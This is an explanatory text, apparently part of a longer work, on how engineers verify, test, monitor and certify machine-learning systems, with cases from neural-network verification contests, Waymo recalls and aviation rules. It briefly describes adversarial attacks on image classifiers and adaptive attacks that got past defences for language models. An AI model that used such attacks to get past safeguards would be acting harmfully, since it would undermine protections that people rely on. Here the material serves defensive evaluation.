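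### The 2026 competition

These benchmarks come from an annual contest that has run since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on equally priced hardware. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. Each benchmark counted equally, and the maximum score was 2,400.

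| Tool | Rank | Score | Problems solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 46.0% | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. Its 46% is roughly what a non-expert could expect from simple methods. Developers built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

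The 93.8% does not measure the share of useful properties that a developer could prove. In 37% of the problems α,β-CROWN solved, the property was false because a counterexample existed. Nearly a third of all problems came from one benchmark with networks of only about 4,000 parameters. Some benchmarks are harder than a random sample because their creators removed the easy cases.

For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which means that the predicted class of a given picture stays the same when every pixel value may change by up to a small number ε. Brightness usually has 255 steps, so ε = 1/255 allows a change of one step. The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on seven benchmarks that also appeared in the previous contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

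| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Photographs, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 95.6% | 80.0% |
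| VGG-16 image network | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

In several benchmarks the problems change from year to year, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gain on CIFAR-100 is large enough to suggest real progress, but scores did not rise sharply overall. The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but it had only 18 problems, and some of them vary only a few pixels. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

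### When verifiers disagree

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, and the contest accepts it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. This means an incorrect proof can earn full marks. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool managed 123. But ACT came tenth overall and solved only 49 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100. The creators of the vision transformer benchmark had removed every picture for which they found a counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT's score on that benchmark could reflect either a real advance or a bug.

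Benchmarks with known answers help check whether verification tools are correct. One encodes 100 instances of 3-SAT as networks, half of them solvable, and four tools answered all 100 correctly. Another hides counterexamples where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. In 2025 all 50 of its properties were false by design, yet two tools reported proofs for some of them, NeuralSAT for 12 and CORA for 18.

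Rounding can also cause disagreement, because a verifier may calculate with exact numbers while the computer running the network rounds them. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results, one under a strict rule and one that allowed an error of one in a million. Under the strict rule, the tool NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, with proofs for 190 of the 200 problems. But α,β-CROWN had reported counterexamples for 29 problems, so the two tools had given opposite answers on at least 19. When the error was allowed, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and it came last.

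But allowing errors can make a true property count as false, as the small network from the start of this section shows. Its output satisfies y ≥ 0.7, but the minimum is exactly 0.7. If a judge lets inputs fall outside their ranges by 0.000001, then x₁ = 0.299999 and x₂ = 0.4 give y = 0.699999, which violates the property.

Under the organisers' new rules for 2026, the input of a counterexample must meet the specification exactly. If a reference run of the network confirms the violation exactly, the counterexample invalidates any claimed proof. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets full marks, but so do tools that claimed a proof. Contradictory answers can therefore both score. In a cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems, Ladner and colleagues credit α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs and Vibecheck with 17 counterexamples, so at least one problem was credited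 with both.

For certification, a tool's report that it has proved a property is therefore weaker evidence than a mathematical proof. To strengthen this evidence, a developer can run a second, independently written verifier and choose one that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors. The developer can also require a margin, for example by proving y ≥ 0.69 when y ≥ 0.68 would be enough for safety. In the long run, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

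### Training a network to be provable

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs over a small box around each training image and includes the worst case within those bounds in the loss. Gradient descent then moves towards weights that keep the answer stable and the bounds tight.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with one of the best current methods. Certified accuracy is the share of 10,000 test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved local robustness within 1,000 seconds. Four of the networks are shown here.

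| Pictures and ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

An ordinary network reaches about 94% on CIFAR-10, as in Jordan's experiments. A developer who wants proofs for changes of two brightness steps therefore gives up about ten points of accuracy, and one who wants proofs for eight steps gives up 37. The proofs also take computing time. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, which used about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Of the two networks at 2/255, the wider one has the lower certified accuracy, but so many of its pictures are undecided that it might have the higher accuracy if given more time.

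### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network, so it works for networks of any size. The developer adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy, and returns the class that wins most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this vote cannot change if the picture moves by less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

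Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58.

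The worst case for the formula is a network that changes its answer at a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the picture is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.58. As the picture moves straight towards the boundary, that share falls gradually and reaches 50% only at the boundary. Any other network that starts with the same 99% keeps its majority over at least the same distance.

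Nobody knows p exactly, so the developer estimates it by sampling. If 688 noisy copies all get the same class, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. One certified prediction thus takes hundreds of runs of the network, and a larger radius takes many more. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same class, the radius rises only to about 0.95. More noise also widens the radius, but it hides detail and lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, an ordinary network of the type Cohen and colleagues used classifies about 76% of pictures correctly. With σ = 0.25, their smoothed version classified 67% correctly, and it was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%.

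The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, and has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling. A radius of 0.58 is also small. If the change is spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 pixel values, each can change by less than half a brightness step.

### Pictures that nobody can define

Galibert and colleagues note that most robustness properties engineers can verify today are local, meaning they cover a small neighbourhood of a chosen input. A new picture from a car's camera will almost never fall within the neighbourhood of a test picture, so the certified accuracy of 66% depends on the i.i.d. assumption, as any test result does. A developer could run the verifier on each new picture, but a car can't wait minutes for an answer. A stable answer may also be wrong, since a network that reports "no pedestrian" for every picture is robust.

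To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, we would need a formal definition of "every image that shows a pedestrian", and nobody has one. A rule that picked out exactly those images from their pixels would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so we would not need the network. Proposals to prove whole AI systems safe also need formal definitions, but of even vaguer concepts, such as harm.

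Researchers have tried to get around this by describing pictures with a few numbers. One benchmark in the 2026 contest uses a generator, a network that draws a road scene from five numbers, one of which sets the distance to the vehicle ahead. The verifier must prove that a second network estimates this distance correctly for every scene in a range. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. Such a proof covers every scene the generator can draw within the range, but a real camera may record a scene that the generator never draws.

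Another benchmark replaces the generator with detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms and tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases, but only for tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Verifying language classifiers raises a similar problem. The sentence classifiers in the contest decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each such question, the benchmark takes many reworded versions, represents each as 30 numbers, and uses the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It found counterexamples for 662 of 1,080 boxes, but these may not correspond to any sentence. A user may also word the question in a way that falls outside the box.

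In a system that relies on cameras, proof can still be useful for the parts that come after perception. The component that decides when to brake may take only a distance and two speeds as inputs, and engineers can write rules for those. The proof then assumes that the measured distance is correct, and the developer has to support that assumption by testing the perception system.

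## Handling inputs outside the tested conditions

Test results, conformal ranges and certified accuracies all depend on the i.i.d. assumption, and some inputs a system receives in use will violate this assumption. The developer may get no warning, because a model returns an answer for any input in the right format.

### How inputs escape the i.i.d. assumption

Inputs often fall outside the tested conditions because the conditions change. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from these two sources but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. The AUC probably fell partly because the network had learned to use an X-ray's source to predict pneumonia, which didn't help with the Indiana images. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia,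 compared with 1% of the NIH's, and a network could tell the two sources apart more than 99.9% of the time.

Familiar conditions can also combine in an unfamiliar way. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a driverless car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then briefly hid the officer. The resulting recall appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Such cases can occur even when the i.i.d. assumption holds, because the test sample may be too small to contain them. If two independent conditions each occur on one trip in 1,000, they coincide on one trip in a million, and a test of 10,000 random trips has about a 1% chance of including both together.

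A system's own actions can also change its inputs. Suppose a steering model copies a human driver and makes a mistake in 0.1% of the situations the human met. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 steps is one. But the first mistake may take the car somewhere the human never drove. If the model then gets every later step wrong, the expected number is 368. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps.

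Something similar can happen to a whole fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but some stopped to request confirmation from remote staff. Waymo said that the requests created a backlog and that the resulting delays added to the congestion.

Finally, an opponent may choose the inputs. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. In 84.8% of the video frames, the classifier labelled it as a different sign that they had chosen. A random sample of stop signs would almost never include one with these stickers, so an error rate measured on such a sample doesn't limit how often an opponent can cause errors.

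### A bound that allows for shift

Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known bound on error under distribution shift in 2010. Call the distribution of the training and test data the source. For a model h that sorts inputs into two classes,

error in use(h) ≤ source error(h) + D + λ

D is a distance between the two input distributions. Any two models from the class under consideration may disagree more or less often on source inputs than on inputs in use, and D is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and error in use that a single model in the class can achieve.

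The proof is short. Let g be the best common model.

1. In use, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree at most D more often in use than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

So the error of h in use is at most its source error plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the two errors of g.

The bound is exact for the papaya stall from the first section. The frozen threshold of 6.0 was just above the true boundary of 5.95, which gave a source error of 0.5% across the island, but half the stall's fruit lay between the two. Suppose the other half is spread evenly over the rest of the scale. Two thresholds disagree only about fruit that lies between them, so D is the largest difference between the stall's and the island's shares of fruit in any one interval. The interval from 5.95 to 6.0 holds 50% of the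 stall's fruit and 0.5% of the island's, so D is 49.5%. A threshold of 5.95 is right in both places, so λ is zero. The bound is therefore 50%, which equals the share of the stall's fruit that the model misjudges.

A buyer can estimate D without tasting anything at the stall, because D depends only on firmness, but estimating λ requires tasting the fruit there. Suppose papayas on the next island have the same spread of firmness as those at home, but the hard ones are tasty and the soft ones are not. Then D is zero and the source error is still 0.5%, yet the model is wrong about 99.5% of the fruit on the next island. Any threshold that is right about a papaya on one island is wrong about an equally firm one on the other, so λ is 100%. If the next island followed the same rule as home, λ would be zero, but the firmness readings would be the same.

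D is also a problem for deep networks. A network could tell Zech's hospitals apart almost perfectly, so D is close to 100% for any class of models that can express that difference. The bound is then vacuous, even though the pneumonia network still did much better than chance in Indiana.

### How far accuracy falls without an opponent

Because the bound seldom gives a useful figure, developers measure the drop on data from other sources. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing classifiers was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures. Larger shifts did more damage, until OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. OpenAI compared it with a standard network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet:

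| Test pictures | Network trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Recht's new ImageNet pictures | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP's training data may have included many sketches, in which case sketches were not a new kind of input for it. In 2025, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings and other artwork from a set of web pictures, trained CLIP models on the rest, and concluded that the presence of such artwork in the training data explains a significant part of the original CLIP's performance. The same year, Fanfei Li and colleagues designed distortions that are unlikely to appear in pictures on the web. The distorted pictures were hard for the models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

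Large models therefore handle unusual images far better than the older benchmarks suggest. A certifier still needs results for the specific product, because a system can do very well in its usual conditions and fail in similar ones. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but in 2026 they repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

### How far it falls when someone attacks

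An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail, often too slightly for people to notice. For an image, the attacker usually keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping each pixel within a set limit, ε, of its original value.

In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 image classifier this way, changing each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 95.2% to 3.5%. Training on attacked pictures raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to 87.3%. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74% under attack. They estimated that larger networks and more data would raise this to about 90% at most, which is also roughly where human accuracy on attacked pictures levels off.

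These figures show only that the attacks used in the test failed, and a better attack may succeed. Proof gives a lower figure, but one that holds against any attack within ε. For the same ε, the network in the 2026 verification contest had a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

Defences that do well against known attacks often fail against new ones. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A developer who expects attacks should therefore use testers who know how the defence works and can adapt their attacks to it.

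### Writing down the design domain and sampling it

The first countermeasure is to limit the system to an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions under which it is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. For driverless cars, this domain is a formal document. Waymo's domain for Northern California includes a map of the area that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles added in November 2025. When Waymo expanded its domain and introduced a new vehicle, it also had to update its passenger safety plan. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the updated plan in August 2026 in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

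A map can show which roads a car may use, but many other conditions change from hour to hour. The document is useful for these conditions only if the car can check each one while driving and a tester can reproduce it. "No heavy rain" meets neither requirement, while "no more than 5 millimetres of rain an hour" can meet both.

The developer then samples the domain deliberately, because random driving rarely includes the unusual parts. Thirteen conditions with three settings each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 15 well-chosen scenarios are enough to include every pair of settings. These scenarios can reveal a fault that two conditions cause together, but they may miss one that needs three, and they don't measure how often a fault occurs. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate in a particular setting is below 1% takes about 300 independent tests there without a failure.

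If testing reveals a weakness, the developer can restrict the conditions in which the system operates while working on a repair. In spring 2026, Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. As a temporary remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA.

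### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A rain gauge can detect rain, but for conditions nobody thought to list, developers use an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the training data. This is harder than ordinary classification because the detector learns only from normal inputs and must recognise abnormal ones of unknown kinds.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs for every distribution. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. If a new variety of papaya is exactly as firm as the familiar one, a detector that measures only firmness cannot tell them apart.

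Detection can fail even if the two kinds never have the same firmness. The familiar papayas a buyer has measured leave gaps between their readings. A papaya whose firmness falls in a gap could be an ordinary one that the buyer had not come across, or a strange variety whose readings all lie in such gaps. The training data are the same in both cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that this defeats every algorithm, even one that may ask for as much data as it needs. They also worked out which further assumptions make detection possible:

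| Assumption about normal and abnormal inputs | Can an algorithm learn to separate them? |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | Not in general |
| More than a fixed distance separates them | Yes |
| They never coincide, and the probability density of one kind varies smoothly | Yes |
| They never coincide, and the normal ones fill a convex region | Not with two or more measurements |
| The same, and the normal ones have a probability density | Yes, but no fixed amount of data is enough for every case |

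When a minimum distance τ separates normal inputs from abnormal ones, the detector can accept any input within τ of some training input and flag all others. It never misses an abnormal input, because none is that close to the training data. It can still raise false alarms, but these become rarer as the training data fill the normal region.

If firmness is measured on a scale of 0 to 10 and τ is 0.5, 20 cells of width 0.5 cover the scale. A normal papaya can cause a false alarm only if no training papaya shares its cell. After m training papayas, the average chance of this is at most 20/(em), where e is about 2.718, so 736 papayas are enough to keep it to 1%. With ten measurements instead of one, there are 20¹⁰ cells, and the same calculation gives nearly 400 trillion papayas.

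Pictures consist of thousands of measurements, so practical detectors depend on abnormal pictures being very different from normal ones. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable when the two clearly differ in both content and style, and they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. A detector for a car's camera could probably flag an X-ray, but it might miss a row of cones across one lane of a freeway, because that scene looks much like any other freeway.

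False alarms are a problem even when a detector works well. Suppose it catches 95% of abnormal inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If one input in 1,000 is abnormal, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct. A Google eye-screening system used in Thai clinics rejected images that were too poor to grade. Emma Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that it had rejected 21% of 1,838 images in its first six months, and nurses had to find another way to handle those patients.

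### Handing over to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if the system has something safer to do. In the Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor watches its state. If the state comes too close to danger, the monitor hands control to a simple controller that engineers have checked. The complex controller can be a neural network with no proven properties.

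Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v. The checked controller just brakes, with deceleration b, and needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The monitor makes a check every τ seconds (here τ is a time), and the car cannot accelerate by more than a. The monitor leaves the network in charge only if the gap is at least

vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the car would cover before the next check at full acceleration, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 20 metres per second, with b = 5, a = 2 and a check every 0.1 seconds, this comes to 42.8 metres. The proof goes from one check to the next:

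1. At the start, the gap is at least the stopping distance.
2. If the monitor leaves the network in charge, the gap will still be at least the stopping distance at the next check, whatever the network does.
3. If the monitor hands over, the brakes stop the car in time.

The car therefore never hits the obstacle. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining, unlike almost every other result about a learned system.

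The monitor depends on the model of the car and the road. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only half the assumed deceleration, a car that starts braking 42.8 metres away hits the obstacle at 13.6 metres per second. The monitor also needs the cameras to measure distance correctly, and it may not trigger braking in a closed lane, which may contain no obstacle for the first few hundred metres.

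The simple controller must also have a safe state to bring the system into. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street, but a car that stops in a fast freeway lane creates a new danger, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

### Monitoring after release

Developers will discover some untested conditions only when the system is in use, so they have to keep counting failures, including harmless ones. Setting the threshold for action in advance helps. If a developer claims at most one closed-lane entry a month on average and records four in one month, the chance of seeing that many is about 2% if the claim is true and the entries are independent.

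Monitoring also has to continue after a repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of software that let cars stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had already received an update. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the update had failed. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after the date Waymo said it had deployed the update.

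### Waymo's freeway suspensions

Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. Its cars then performed badly when a normally open lane or ramp was closed for roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, describes the early incidents. On 11 April 2026 one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more such incidents followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures.

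On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where roadwork was under way. In a post quoted by SFist (2026), a passenger described a car that sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and confirmed a pause in several markets that week.

Waymo found two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better detection alone would not have fixed the second fault, which appears when a closure and another hazard occur together. Sampling conditions in pairs can reveal this kind of combination, provided that the list of conditions includes closures.

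Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel and returned to freeways on 25 June. The fix used several of the countermeasures above. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also made better use of information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

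That did not stop Waymo's cars from entering closed lanes. Rivers reports that Waymo's next recall documents list eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) notes that the agency pointed out that the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps.

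Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed a recall for the closed-lane problem. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events. At the end of November it still had no repair, and the only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways while city service continued.

The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the fault. The incident counts (13 in April and May, 11 in October and November) cannot show whether the June repair helped, because they leave out the closures that the cars passed correctly. Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry to demonstrate that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000. Seven cars passing the same cones on the same night would count as little more than one independent encounter. Simulation could produce enough encounters much faster, but the DMV would then have to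 judge whether the simulator includes the signs, cones and police cars that the software misread on the road.

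## Building the case for certification in aviation, cars and medicine

Error bounds, repeated training runs, tests, proofs and monitors each cover part of a system's behaviour, and a certifier has to decide whether they are enough together to certify the system. Aviation has some of the strictest rules for this decision, and manufacturers and regulators have been working since 2019 to apply them to machine learning.

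### How certifiers check ordinary software

Most airborne software follows DO-178C, a standard that the European and American authorities both accept. Engineers write down what the system must do, break this into more detailed requirements, and write code for each one. If a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the height with 500, and a tester can try 499 and 501 feet. Reviewers also trace each line of code back to a requirement, because a line that serves no requirement may do something nobody wanted. For the same reason, testers record which lines their tests have run.

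A presentation of a draft standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), lists three things this approach relies on: people derive the design from engineering knowledge, other people can review it, and the code traces back to requirements. None of these holds for a trained model, because its behaviour comes from data, its design is too complex for people to follow directly, and the value of a particular weight, such as −0.0312, cannot be traced to a requirement.

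Measuring test coverage also stops being useful. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can achieve 100% coverage, because every input passes through the whole network.

Other parts of the old approach still work. The program that multiplies inputs by weights is ordinary code, which engineers can trace and test as before. A frozen model is a fixed function, and its developer can control which version is installed on the aircraft. But none of this gives a reason to believe that the weights meet the requirements.

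Regulators have acknowledged this gap. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, for example, finds that existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

### Failure categories and assurance levels

Aviation authorities classify failures by their worst credible effect. The table gives the limits for large aeroplanes. The last column applies the rule of three, with 95% confidence, to a single machine that runs without failure.

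| Category | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Assurance level | Testing needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A | 340,000 years |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 3,400 years |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 34 years |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 10⁻³ | D | 4 months |
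| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | None |

The assurance level determines how much work the developer must do. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. It explicitly does not assign software a failure rate. Engineers calculate the hourly probabilities of failure from hardware failure rates, and rely on the development process to keep serious mistakes out of the software. So even for conventional software, nobody has shown by testing that a level A program fails less than once in a billion hours.

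### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

For machine learning, EASA proposes a process called learning assurance. It is meant to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the model performs, generalises and withstands disturbances well enough. Engineers draw the conventional development process as a V, with requirements down the left side and testing up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W.

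EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, a study with a developer of aircraft vision systems, applies this process to a camera system that detects other aircraft. With invented figures, the steps for such a system would be:

1. Requirements. The developer specifies what the model must do and under which conditions, for example to miss at most one light aircraft in 1,000 at a distance of three kilometres, in daylight and clear air. Engineers check that these requirements are correct and complete.
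2. Data management. The developer collects and labels images, records where they came from, and divides them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Planning the training. The developer chooses the network design, the learning algorithm and the measures of performance, and records the settings.
4. Training. The developer trains candidate models and uses the validation set to choose one.
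5. Verification of the trained model. The developer measures its error on the test set, estimates how well it generalises, and checks that small disturbances do not change its answers too much.
6. Implementation. Engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps by rounding its weights to 8 bits. They have to show that the conversion does not degrade it.
7. Verification on the aircraft's computer. The developer repeats the tests on the converted model and integrates it with the rest of the system.
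8. Final checks. Independent reviewers confirm that the team handled the data and training correctly, and that the finished component meets the requirements from step 1.

Step 7 is necessary because the computer used for training and the one in the aircraft can round numbers differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that any later hardware change requires a new analysis to decide which steps the developer must repeat.

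Step 2 is hard because the images must cover the whole design domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one approach EASA suggests is to divide the domain into small boxes and count the examples in each. With ten conditions, each divided into ten parts, there are ten billion boxes. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) instead compares the data with the expected distribution for one condition at a time. This requires far fewer checks but can miss combinations. For example, a dataset can contain the right share of hazy images and the right share of images with a low sun, but no images with both.

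Someone also has to define the domain first. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the domain from recorded data and measures how far the derived domain differs from an independently specified one. This comparison matters because data will always look complete when checked against a domain derived only from them.

In step 5, EASA's guidance calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds". The MLEAP project, which EASA set up partly to find out how developers could provide them, got vacuous results for its two large networks. A developer can still bound the average error by testing the frozen model on new data, which is usually the best evidence available for it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) objects that statistical testing alone is insufficient, because no finite test set can establish correctness over a large input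 space. This objection is right for claims about every input, such as robustness throughout the domain, but a generalisation bound concerns only an average.

### From guidance to rules

The W-shaped process comes from EASA's Concept Papers, which are guidance and not law. EASA began to turn them into rules with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it published on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal has these main requirements for learned systems:

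- Data: training, validation and test data must represent the conditions of use. Developers must be able to trace the data, keep the sets independent of one another, control the quality of the data and its labels, and manage bias.
- Generalisation and robustness: developers must verify performance and robustness, and deal with unintended behaviour and with inputs from outside the intended domain.
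- Monitoring: organisations must define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep records for investigators.

The proposal sets no single error rate or minimum number of test cases, since these depend on the use. It does not allow a model to learn during operation, but a developer can retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

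120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide for drone operators, lists further exclusions, including any system whose failure could be catastrophic. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that makes decisions or acts under human oversight (Level 2).

The specifications will have little force until EASA connects them to its existing rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic, which it plans to do through a second proposal. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 the agency was still moving towards requirements for each of these domains.

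Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper appeared on 3 June 2026, and EASA took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to systems that reason from explicit rules and facts, and to Level 3, where a person may be remote or absent (EASA (2026)). The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes several other proposals in it:

- Since nobody can trace a network's output to a requirement, the declared operating conditions serve as a substitute. The developer shows that the system works within those conditions and keeps it there.
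- A system that makes flying safer overall may qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. This never applies to the most catastrophic failures, and a board at EASA decides each case.
- A system may run in "shadow operations" to gather data from real flights.

Checking that an input falls within the declared operating conditions is a weak substitute for tracing code. In the wheels-up example, a reviewer can see from the code why the warning sounds at 499 feet. When a camera image falls within the declared conditions, the reviewer can conclude only that the developer intended the model to handle it.

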